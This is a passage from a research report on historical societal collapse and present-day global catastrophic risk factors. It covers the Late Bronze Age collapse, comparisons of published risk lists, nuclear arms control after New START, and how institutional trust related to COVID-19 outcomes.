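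With 168 cases, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from chance, and gaps in ancient records make real links even harder to detect. The result is therefore better evidence against a strong common pattern than against a weak one. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) write in a policy brief that the vast majority of more than 150 past crises ended in disasters such as massive loss of life and the failure of critical institutions. In the French Wars of Religion, more than 3 million people died from violence, famine or disease. By contrast, when rulers of the Inka empire fought over a succession in the late 15th century, there was little effect on anyone else.

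*Crises Averted* scores severity by counting how many of 15 possible outcomes occurred, which doesn't distinguish a society that lost a tenth of its people from one that lost half. More importantly for identifying precursors, the database contains only crises, so it can show what happened once a society was in trouble but not how often the same pressures didn't lead to a crisis.

Hoyer and colleagues partly address this by examining four societies that showed the usual pressures and early violence but avoided the worst: early republican Rome, Chartist-era England, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era. Rome's population more than tripled between about 509 and 287 BC, while its territory nearly doubled. A few patrician families held most of the good land and all the high offices. In 494 BC many commoners withdrew to a hill outside the city to protest debt,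 rents and conscription.

The patricians gave way repeatedly over the next two centuries. They cancelled debts, ended debt bondage, distributed land and accepted tribunes who represented the commoners. They had a strong reason to compromise, because Rome was fighting its neighbours almost every decade and needed the commoners as soldiers. Conquest also supplied farmland to give away. When expansion slowed in the late second century BC, the same grievances over land and debt returned, and this time senators murdered the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus. More than a century of intermittent civil war followed.

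Rome's reforms may have prevented a civil war in the fourth century BC, but the case doesn't separate their effect from that of new land or outside enemies. Early Rome also seems to have had little fiscal distress, as one would expect from the multiplied index in a mild crisis, although the financial records are too poor to show much. Whether Russia's reforms count as a success depends heavily on the end date chosen. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 and avoided a general uprising, but revolution overthrew the monarchy in 1917.

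### The Late Bronze Age collapse

Around 1250 BC a few rich states dominated the eastern Mediterranean. They included Egypt, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey, the Mycenaean palace kingdoms of Greece and trading ports such as Ugarit on the Syrian coast. Their rulers exchanged gifts, grain and metal. All of them used bronze, an alloy of copper and tin. Cyprus had plenty of copper, but tin came from distant mines.

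By about 1150 BC the Hittite empire had collapsed, fire had destroyed the main Mycenaean palaces, and attackers had burned Ugarit, which nobody rebuilt. People in Greece stopped writing for several centuries. Egypt survived but lost its territory in Canaan. The Phoenician city-states, a short way down the coast from Ugarit, suffered relatively little damage. Kemp notes in the MOROS documentation that the collapse took decades and that 1177 BC, the date historians often give, is a rough marker.

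The date of this collapse comes from Egypt, where Ramesses III claimed a great victory over a coalition now known as the Sea Peoples. In his inscriptions, he blamed these invaders for destroying the Hittites and others, and many older historians believed him. But he had good reason to exaggerate the power of an enemy he had beaten. Egyptian reliefs also show some of the invaders travelling with families and ox-carts, which suggests that they were migrants as well as raiders. If they were escaping famine or disorder at home, the invasions were partly a result of a collapse already under way.

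Drought is the leading candidate for an earlier cause. An Egyptian king recorded sending grain to keep the Hittites alive, and pollen from Syria and Cyprus indicates a drier climate. In 2016 the archaeologists Bernard Knapp and Sturt Manning objected that the dates were too imprecise to show that the drying came before the destruction. In 2023 Manning and other colleagues published better evidence, using tree rings from Gordion, in central Anatolia, to identify a severe drought in about 1198 to 1196 BC, around the time the Hittites abandoned their capital. Granaries that could cover one bad harvest might not have covered several in a row. But this record comes from one region and can't explain the burned palaces in Greece.

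Others have proposed earthquakes or revolts against the palaces as causes. The archaeologist Eric Cline argues in *1177 B.C.* (2014) that no single cause was enough. He describes drought, earthquakes, invasion and unrest striking states that depended on one another, so that each state's collapse deprived the others of supplies and allies. His explanation fits the evidence well, but it is hard to refute because it would also fit many other combinations of misfortunes.

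The Phoenician cities survived the Late Bronze Age collapse and went on to build a trading network across the Mediterranean, even though they had lost many of the same trading partners as the palace states that fell. Dependence on trade therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps palace officials who controlled production could not adapt when supplies stopped, while merchants who traded on their own account could. Few Phoenician records survive from the period, so this is conjecture. Both palace control and long-distance trade had also been in place during generations of prosperity, so an observer in 1250 BC could have listed them as weaknesses without knowing when, or whether, they would matter.

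### People who fared better afterwards

Many archaeologists think "collapse" is often the wrong word. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, emphasises how much survived the end of famous states. Classic Maya kings lost power and many southern cities emptied, for example, but millions of people speak Mayan languages today. The political order ended, and most of the surviving evidence about it comes from the people who ran it, because palaces and royal inscriptions last far longer than farmers' tools.

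Losing a state could even leave people better off. By one estimate quoted by Resilience, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. Peasants may well have eaten better once they stopped paying imperial taxes. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's book, raises the possibility that collapse was not always the disaster that elite records suggest.

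Survivors of a societal collapse can eat better than before even after enormous loss of life, and having fewer mouths to feed may be one reason. An assessment that uses historical cases should therefore record deaths, living standards and the fate of institutions separately, because a dataset that records only the end of a state can't show which of these changed, or for whom.

### What carries over to the present

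The evidence that some people were better off after a collapse applies poorly today, because those people had somewhere to go. A farmer who grew her own food could sometimes move beyond the tax collector's reach. Most people today buy their food, and its production depends on fuel, fertiliser and electricity that they cannot make themselves. States also claim nearly all habitable land, so almost the whole world is now "caged", Kemp's term for places that people cannot easily leave.

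Tainter thought that a modern state surrounded by strong rivals would not collapse alone, since others would prop it up or absorb it, and that the next true collapse would have to be global. But the links between modern states that make rescue possible could also spread the failure of a superpower. The historical datasets contain no close equivalent to such a failure.

Analysts should not use the 200-year pattern to predict when modern states will collapse. Scheffer and colleagues studied only pre-modern states, and even among those the risk of collapse levelled off, so some lasted for millennia. Structural-demographic theory applies better to modern states because researchers have adapted its measures to industrial economies. But it predicts domestic unrest, so an analyst would still have to estimate how unrest in a particular country could lead to a global catastrophe.

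The importance of vulnerability is the finding that applies best to modern societies. Case studies and comparative work both support it, and the mechanism isn't limited to agrarian societies or monarchies. A government without money or public trust will struggle to respond to a pandemic, just as it would to a failed harvest. Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, warns that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones. According to CrisisDB, rising stress is poor evidence of how severe the eventual crisis will be.

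No pre-modern state could have caused a global catastrophe by collapsing. The closest modern test of that risk is the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991 with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, none of which exploded. But the break-up was mostly peaceful, and a long civil war in a nuclear-armed state would be much more dangerous.

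## Comparing the published lists of risk factors

Five conditions recur across the main kinds of published list: hostility between great powers, climate change, other ecological damage, failing institutions and AI. Inequality and polarisation rank high in surveys of officials and business leaders but are rarely main entries in existential-risk research. Several of the lists share authors or draw on one another, so counting how many lists name a condition overstates the agreement.

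### How each list came about

Four of the eight main sources rest on theory. In *Synchronous Failure* (2015), Thomas Homer-Dixon and his co-authors traced global crises to three trends: an economy growing large relative to the Earth's resources, denser connections and declining diversity. Their cases were the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–09, which fell far short of a global catastrophe. According to Jehn and colleagues' summary, Avin and co-authors (2018) classified global catastrophic risks by which critical systems are affected, how harm spreads and how prevention and mitigation fail. Ord's *The Precipice* concerns existential catastrophe over the next century. Arnscheidt and colleagues cover global catastrophe, collapse and extinction.

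Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, combined a literature review, a survey and two expert consultations for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council. They asked specialists which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe (such as one that kills 10% of humanity) or an existential one, without setting a time horizon. From 254 responses, they listed the ten hazards with the highest agreement, including pandemics, nuclear winter and infrastructure disruption. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict said it could escalate, while respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods.

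The percentage who agree is unreliable when few people answer, and the briefing excluded only hazards with fewer than five responses. If 55% of experts thought a hazard could escalate, five chosen at random would all say yes about one time in 20, giving it 100% agreement. Harmful algal blooms also made the top ten, although the briefing describes their effects as dead fish, poisoned seafood and economic losses, which is far less severe than a tenth of humanity dying. Some respondents probably applied a lower threshold. The catalogue had no entry for climate change or AI, so respondents added both themselves.

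Sundaram and Mani wrote *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025) as background for the 2023 briefing, though its later date makes it look like a successor. The review adds no new survey, so it has no column in the table below.

*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), written for the financial sector, reviews existing risk reports and identifies 14 stresses, up from 12 in a preliminary Cascade Institute list. To qualify, a stress had to be slow, weaken a system, and either span several continents or affect most of humanity. The paper sets no minimum death toll. It counts how many of nine global systems each stress affects, which measures only breadth, and does not rank the stresses by severity. Climate heating, changing energy supply, polarisation and AI each affect six systems.

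The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts about risks in 2026, 2028 and 2036. Asked for the top risk of 2026, 18% chose geoeconomic confrontation (the use of sanctions, trade and investment as weapons) and 14% chose state-based armed conflict. The rankings for 2028 and 2036 differ greatly. Geoeconomic confrontation falls from first to 19th, while harm from AI rises from 30th to fifth. Extreme weather ranks first for 2036, followed by biodiversity loss.

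For its 2026 *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations asked 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. They rated failure to act on climate change the most important. *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that 36% expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within a year, and 76% within seven years. Those effects could be as mild as higher prices, so the answers aren't forecasts of a catastrophe.

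Such rankings are easy to misread in press coverage. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* reports that war has climbed 16 places since the first survey in 2024. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) specifies that war rose in the ranking by imminence. Climate inaction still ranked first by importance.

### Rules for coding the labels

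Before counting how often publications name each risk factor, someone has to decide which labels mean the same thing. For *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025) scanned 2,299 publications, analysed 59 and sorted the crises named in those 59 into 24 categories. Climate change appeared in 51 publications, human health crises in 41, inequality in 28 and conflicts and wars in 26. Human health crises came second partly because the category combined pandemics, mental illness and chronic disease.

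A workable rule is to merge two labels if the same evidence would measure both. "Geopolitical transition" and "geopolitical tension" roughly meet this test, but "inequality" and "lack of economic opportunity" don't, because a country can be equal and poor. The coder should keep the original wording so that others can redo the sorting.

The coder then marks each label as a hazard (an event) or a risk factor (a condition). A pandemic is a hazard, while growing contact between people and wild animals is a risk factor. Some labels cover both and need both codes.

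Lists that cite one another or share authors should count as one source. The table therefore groups its columns into three traditions: existential-risk research (the first four), research on systemic crises (the next two) and surveys of decision-makers (the last two). F marks a risk factor and H marks a hazard or other sudden event. A dash means the condition is not a main entry, though the source may discuss it elsewhere.

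| Condition | Avin 2018 | Ord 2020 | Stauffer and colleagues | Arnscheidt 2025 | Homer-Dixon 2015 | Lawrence and colleagues | World Economic Forum | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power hostility and war | – | F | H | F | – | F | F, H | F, H |
| Failing institutions | F | F | – | – | – | F | F | F |
| Inequality | – | – | – | – | – | F | F | F |
| Polarisation and disinformation | – | – | – | – | – | F | F | F |
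| Economic and financial stress | – | F | – | – | – | F | F, H | H |
| Climate change | – | F, H | F | H | – | F | F, H | F |
| Ecological damage and scarcity | – | F, H | H | – | F | F | F | F |
| Infectious disease | – | H | F, H | H | – | F | H | H |
| AI | – | H | F, H | H | – | F | F, H | F, H |
| Fragile infrastructure and technology | – | – | H | F | – | – | H | H |
| Dense connections, low diversity | F | – | – | F | F | F | – | – |

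The loosest match is between failing institutions and the World Economic Forum's "erosion of human rights and/or civic freedoms". Removing this match would not change the result, because respondents to the UN survey also rated the breakdown of the rule of law.

### How independent the sources are

Inequality's place on all three lists does not amount to three separate findings, because Lawrence and colleagues drew on earlier World Economic Forum and UN reports. The people and institutions involved are also connected. Homer-Dixon directs the Cascade Institute, which published the list of 14 stresses, and he and Arnscheidt co-wrote *Global systemic risk* with Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues. Mani and Sundaram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, helped to write the UN briefing, and Avin gave feedback on it, according to its acknowledgements. Their centre is also a partner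 in the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis* programme.

Jehn and colleagues looked for shared foundations across the whole field. They collected 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and linked those with overlapping reference lists. After discarding unconnected and irrelevant documents, they had 1,105 in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. Every cluster shares some references with the others. The largest overlaps connect the AI and climate clusters to the field's early conceptual texts. A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in the conceptual and food-security clusters, and authors in the US and the UK contributed about 60% of the publications.

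When an AI paper and a climate paper list the same risk factor, both may have taken it from the same early text. The study can't show how often this happens, because researchers also cite work they disagree with. Some of the overlap also comes from the study's method, which excluded about half of the original documents because they shared too few references with the main group.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and most research on it has no citation link to this field. That makes nuclear specialists a useful outside check on what existential-risk researchers conclude about great-power hostility.

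### Where the traditions differ

Dense connections and low diversity appear in both research traditions, but the surveys have no main entry for them. The nearest survey entries, such as supply chain collapse, describe what happens when connections fail. Survey respondents may find a breakdown easier to picture than the structure that spreads it. Only Lawrence and colleagues have a separate main entry for demographic imbalance, meaning ageing workforces in rich countries and young people without prospects in poor ones.

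Inequality and polarisation are missing from the main entries in all four existential-risk columns. The table doesn't show why, but it may be because the path from them to extinction is long and hard to specify, or because the field began with technological hazards.

The lists disagree most sharply about economic growth. In the literature that Rakowski and colleagues reviewed, the prevailing economic system was by far the most commonly cited driver apart from the crises themselves, largely because authors thought it depended on endless growth. The reviewers classed the views in at least 11 of the 59 publications as anticapitalist, antiglobalist or Marxist, and none was clearly libertarian or pro-capitalist. Ord and the World Economic Forum list the opposite problem, stagnation or a downturn. Both sides could be right, but combining their concerns in a single table row for "economic stress"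 hides the disagreement.

Nearly every recent list includes AI, but Ord treats it mainly as a direct threat, while Lawrence and colleagues treat it mainly as a slow pressure on other systems. Jehn and colleagues found papers arguing that AI's existential risk is overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention.

### Why recurrence is not evidence of causation

A condition may appear on many lists because it is dangerous, but also because the lists' authors or respondents read the same reports or watched the same news. Biodiversity decline fell 17 places in the UN survey's ranking by imminence between 2024 and 2026, and biological risks lost more perceived importance than any other category. Neither shift shows that the danger shrank. According to allAfrica, the UN authors caution that environmental risks lower on the list may only be less visible.

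Respondents to the UN survey also identified 705 links between risks, and rated the one between geopolitical tension and large-scale war the strongest. This is plausible, but it is an opinion about a cause, and nobody measured the effect. The academic literature is often no better. Rakowski and colleagues found 30 publications that named drivers, but most did not analyse how those drivers worked.

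It is reasonable to start by investigating the conditions that appear on several lists, but their recurrence shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by much. A condition that no list names may also matter, particularly if nobody has felt its effects yet.

### Whether "polycrisis" is a useful concept

Critics say that "polycrisis" is a buzzword for many bad things happening at once. Rakowski and colleagues have some evidence for this. After reading the full texts, they excluded 45 publications that used the idea only as a buzzword and kept 59. Other objections are that entangled crises are nothing new and that the term may reflect the outlook of capitalist elites.

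Defenders reply that the concept requires a causal connection. *Understanding polycrisis* argues that nobody can understand the resulting harm by studying one system alone. If a food shortage and a debt crisis strike in the same year but neither affects the other, they are just a coincidence. But if the cost of importing food pushes governments into default, and those governments can then no longer subsidise bread, a lender who looks only at the debt will misjudge both problems.

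This is a good defence of the definition, but much of the literature doesn't meet its standard. Most publications in the review described the connections in narrative form, a handful mapped them, and only one used a system dynamics model, which simulates how quantities change one another over time. The definition also sets no clear level of severity. The Cascade Institute's earlier wording required crises to "significantly degrade humanity's prospects", while its current programme page requires only "major human harm", a threshold that a regional famine could meet. An assessor who uses the word should therefore name the causal link and state the expected scale of harm separately.

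## Political, social and economic conditions

Political, social and economic conditions can create hazards, weaken the response to them, or slow recovery. There is much less evidence about recovery than about hazards and responses.

### Hostility between great powers

Hostility drives weapons programmes and also makes leaders quicker to interpret an accident as an attack. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The pilot corrected his course before the fighters met. According to 80,000 Hours, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, already on high alert, asked President Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation.

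Hostility between states also weakens their response to shared dangers. In 2022 China left climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan. The two countries met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022.

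The best example of rival governments cooperating against a shared threat is the eradication of smallpox. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign, which succeeded by 1980, while they were pointing thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. The world also survived far larger nuclear arsenals than today's, with more than 64,000 warheads in 1986 compared with 12,187 in January 2026. But the 1986 peak came a year after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won, so the number of warheads is a poor guide to how hostile two governments are.

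Military stockpiles of nuclear warheads and world military spending are both growing. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, available for use. This is about 130 more than a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though 1,000 warheads would still be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile. SIPRI's yearbook summary (2026) reports that world military spending rose for the 11th year running in 2025, to $2.9 trillion, or 2.5% of world GDP.

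Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025 and 65 conflicts involving at least one state, both the highest since the series began in 1946. SIPRI counts only six conflicts between states, but both sources find that the number doubled in 2025. They disagree about whether 2025 was deadlier than 2024. SIPRI, using another dataset, finds that deaths fell by 4% to 238,000, while Uppsala reports a sharp rise to about 244,600. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the total above 255,000 using Uppsala's data. An assessor who switches source between years could therefore create a false trend or hide a real one.

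That count gives the same weight to the few days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 as to the war in Ukraine, in which Uppsala recorded at least 94,700 deaths that year. The United States, Russia and China did not fight each other directly in any of the six conflicts on SIPRI's list, so the record is only indirect evidence about great-power war.

### What followed the expiry of New START

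New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that some form of treaty limit had been in place since 1972. The treaty had already lost much of its value before it expired, because on-site inspections stopped in 2020 due to COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

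President Trump declined a Russian proposal that both countries voluntarily keep to the expired nuclear treaty's limits for another year. Internazionale's *Russia says it won't breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. An American official indicated that the United States would expand its forces only "if directed by the President", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021.

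The quick talks did not produce a new treaty. Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In May, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended without a final document for the third time in a row.

On 19 November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. The presidents also repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev declaration. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done the same in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so an assessor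 shouldn't take the wording as a sign of better relations.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* gives more grounds for hope. The United States and Russia still operate several Cold War arrangements for avoiding accidental war, including advance notice of missile launches. China voluntarily notified the United States of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026, which suggests it might accept a three-way agreement. It might even accept the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. But this limit could be unstable without verification.

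Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that governments can rebuild the old treaty system among three nuclear peers, and suggests that they have more scope to agree on military uses of AI. Neither side can currently inspect the other's forces, so a breach of the old limits could take longer to detect.

### Democratic and administrative institutions

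Courts, legislatures and a free press can restrain a reckless leader, and they make it harder for subordinates to hide bad news. Matt Korda of SIPRI warns that, as some nuclear-armed states become more authoritarian, we can no longer assume that their leaders will receive accurate information in a crisis. A government with a weak administration is also less able to trace infections or distribute food once a disaster has begun.

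Democracies have almost never gone to war with each other, which is the usual evidence that democracy reduces hazards. But many of them have also been allies or close trading partners, so democracy may not be the only reason. On disaster response, Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had about as many natural disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Deaths were also lower in democracies and in countries with better institutions. These disasters were local and help could arrive from outside, so the findings may not apply to a global catastrophe.

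The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to score countries on factors such as press freedom and election fairness. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies were in the majority. About 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this decline in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They used indicators that depend less on judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts might have scored countries more harshly because they were reading a lot of gloomy news. V-Dem's defenders reply that a government can take over the courts and the media and still hold elections it might lose, so the simpler indicators would miss some of the damage. Both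 sides could be partly right, and an assessor should be more confident about well-documented declines in particular countries than about the size of the global trend.

### Inequality and competition among elites

Inequality can weaken the response to a hazard. For example, people who can't afford to miss work are less able to isolate during an epidemic. Rival elites can add to the danger if they refuse to accept election results or compete for support by provoking a foreign enemy.

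*The Trouble with Trust* (Frank Elgar and colleagues, 2020), a study of COVID-19 in 84 countries, found that more unequal countries had more deaths in the 30 days after their tenth recorded death, adjusting for population size, age and wealth. The study covers only the first wave and relies on official death counts, which were less complete in some countries than in others. The historical evidence on rival elites concerns domestic unrest, not global catastrophe.

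According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 10% of adults own about three-quarters of the world's personal wealth, while the poorest half own 2%. Fewer than 60,000 people together own three times as much as the poorest half. Researchers have no comparable global figure for competition among elites, but they have estimated it for a few countries from indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers per person.

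In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty estimates that the richest tenth of Europeans owned about 90% of the continent's wealth in 1910, compared with roughly 60% a century later. Two world wars followed the 1910 peak, but it's hard to show that inequality caused them, and the wars themselves destroyed much of the wealth at the top. This history is therefore only weak evidence for or against the idea that concentrated wealth makes catastrophe more likely.

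### Trust and shared information

A government can organise a quarantine, but it needs most people to comply voluntarily. People are less likely to comply when they distrust officials or one another, or when they can't agree on whether there is an emergency.

Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines in an experiment with about 4,000 people each in Britain and the United States. Seeing the misinformation reduced the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points. But participants stated their intentions immediately after seeing the material, and some may have changed their minds by the time they could get a vaccine.

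A late 2023 OECD survey of people in 30 mostly rich countries found that 44% had little or no trust in their national government, while 39% had moderately high or high trust. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson et al., 2025) combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries and found that between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliament fell by about nine percentage points in democracies, but trust in the police rose by about 13. In an emergency, trust in the police may matter more, since people deal with police and health workers more often than with legislators.

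### How trust affected COVID-19 outcomes

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, The Lancet, 2022) is the largest early comparison of countries. It covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Official counts missed many infections, so the researchers estimated the true number with a model. They adjusted for influences that governments couldn't quickly change, such as population density and altitude, then looked for conditions associated with the remaining differences.

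Countries with more trust in government, more trust between people and less corruption had fewer infections. These countries also vaccinated more people where vaccines were widely available. Denmark is at about the 75th percentile for both kinds of trust. If the associations were causal, raising every less trusting country to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut global infections by about 13% (uncertainty range 6% to 18%). Doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40% (24% to 51%).

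The evidence on weak administration is mixed. People reduced their movements more in less corrupt countries, which suggests that honest administration helped. But well-known indices of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infection or fatality rates. One of them ranked the United States and Britain first and second in the world in 2019, and both later had high death tolls. These indices measure whether a country has laboratories and plans, but a country can have both without people following its advice.

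The study can't establish that trust caused the difference. A government that has run good hospitals for decades earns trust and also handles epidemics well, so part of the apparent effect of trust may be due to the hospitals. The study also compares whole countries, so it doesn't show that trusting individuals were less likely to be infected. It left most of the variation in infection rates between countries unexplained, and its data end before the Omicron variant spread through many countries that had kept infections low.

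Elgar and colleagues found a partly opposite result. In their early data, confidence in public institutions was associated with fewer deaths, but trust between people was associated with more. Perhaps trusting people kept meeting one another during the first weeks, before they knew how dangerous the virus was. A later study by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2023) compared American states, which avoids some of the differences between national governments. Adjusted death rates ranged from 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona, and states with more trust between people tended to have lower rates. Those states also tended to have less poverty and more education, so it is still hard to separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other factors.

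Together, the three studies make it likely that trust in institutions helped, while the effect of trust between people seems to have depended on timing. These effects may not carry over to a pandemic that could kill 10% of humanity. If a disease killed a third of those infected, fear might keep people at home whether or not they trusted the government. But nurses and lorry drivers would still have to go to work, and distrust of official promises to protect them could do much more damage than it did in 2020.

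### Financial fragility

A financial system is fragile when a modest loss can force many lenders and borrowers to cut spending or sell assets at once. A government that has just rescued its banks has less money to respond to a pandemic or a famine, and the hardship caused by the financial crisis may bring more aggressive leaders to power.

In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. They found that far-right parties increased their vote share by an average of 30% after a financial crisis, so a party with 10% of the vote would rise to 13%. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect. In Germany, Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, failed in 1931. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues later found that support for the Nazis rose more in places with stronger ties to the bank.

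Most financial crises don't bring a regime like the Nazis to power. The United States had thousands of bank failures during the Great Depression and remained a democracy. After 2008, central banks and governments stopped a worldwide banking crisis from becoming a second Great Depression.

The International Monetary Fund's *Global Debt Monitor 2025* puts total public and private debt at just above 235% of world GDP in 2024, about the same as in 2023. In October 2025 the Fund projected that public debt alone would pass 100% of world GDP by 2029, its highest level since 1948. That earlier debt came from the Second World War, and decades of rapid growth followed. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because post-war governments could cut military spending and had young workforces, while many of today's indebted governments are raising military spending and have ageing populations.

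High debt can also mean that a government responded well to a crisis. Many states borrowed heavily in 2020 to buy vaccines and pay people to stay at home. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a government could borrow again in an emergency, which the debt-to-GDP ratio doesn't show.

### What global averages hide

Researchers can add up warheads and military spending across the world, but they measure trust and elite competition only within countries. They combine national measures of debt and democracy into global ones, and each way of combining them hides different information.

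V-Dem's estimate that 72% of the world's people live in autocracies depends heavily on India, which has about 18% of the world's people and which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy. If its experts had placed India just across the line between autocracy and democracy, the figure would be 54%, even with no change in conditions there. Trends in inequality also depend on what is compared. The *World Inequality Report 2022* found that between 1980 and 2020 the income gap between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap between rich and poor people within countries nearly doubled. Global debt totals don't show who owes the money or in which currency. According to the UN trade body's *A World of Debt* (2025), 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on health or on education.

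North Korea has nuclear weapons but no independent polling, and people in other authoritarian states may be afraid to answer surveys of trust honestly. A global average of trust would therefore leave out some of the countries that matter most or include possibly unreliable answers from them.

A better approach is to choose the countries according to the hazard. For nuclear war, the quality of institutions matters most in the nine nuclear-armed states, and an average over 179 countries would mostly reflect countries without nuclear weapons. For a pandemic, any country that can't detect an outbreak is a danger to the rest, so the analyst should look at the weakest health systems as well as the average. For a financial crisis, the United States matters far more than its share of world population suggests, because so much of the world borrows in dollars.

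### Whether worse conditions in the past are reassuring

Inequality, autocracy and public debt have all been higher at some time in the past century or so, and humanity survived. This is good evidence that none of them reliably leads to catastrophe, but weaker evidence that they are safe today, because nobody could have destroyed civilisation with the weapons of 1910, however unequal Europe was. The Cold War is a better comparison because hostility and large nuclear arsenals coexisted for about 40 years, but it is only one case, and incidents such as the U-2 flight might have ended differently.

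A stronger objection to the assumption that capable states make the world safer is that they also create some of the worst hazards. Only a government with a large budget and many scientists could have built the Cold War arsenals or run the Soviet biological weapons programme. China's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, in part because the state was strong enough to take grain from villages and officials were too frightened to report the starvation. A world dictatorship that nobody could remove would also require a very capable state.

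The same government can suppress a warning and then respond forcefully to the emergency it warned of. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Three weeks later the authorities sealed off the city of 11 million people, and strict controls then kept China's COVID-19 deaths low until late 2022. Enforcing the lockdown took a strong state, but one that also tolerated criticism might have acted on the warning sooner.

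An assessor should record a state's capacity separately from the limits on its power. More capacity to test for diseases or distribute food lowers risk in almost any political system. The effect of more capacity to coerce people or develop weapons depends on who can refuse an order and whether anyone can tell the leader that a policy is failing.

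## Environmental damage and technological dependence

Climate change is unlikely to kill everyone directly. Extreme warming could bring famine and deadly heat to much of the tropics, but people could still live and farm at higher latitudes. Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe by itself this century at about one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. The larger worry is that a hotter planet with damaged ecosystems makes other disasters more likely and leaves people less able to cope with them.

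A drought can use up the grain reserve that a country would need after a war, or drive refugees across a tense border. ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* describes how COVID-19 lockdowns restricted the movement of workers in Africa, the Middle East and Asia during one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after disasters, thinks the two together strained food supplies far more than either would have alone, though it gives no measurement. Ecological loss also increases other risks. Clearing a forest brings people into contact with animals that carry unfamiliar viruses, and a region that has lost its topsoil has less food to spare when harvests fail elsewhere.

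### The dispute over Climate Endgame

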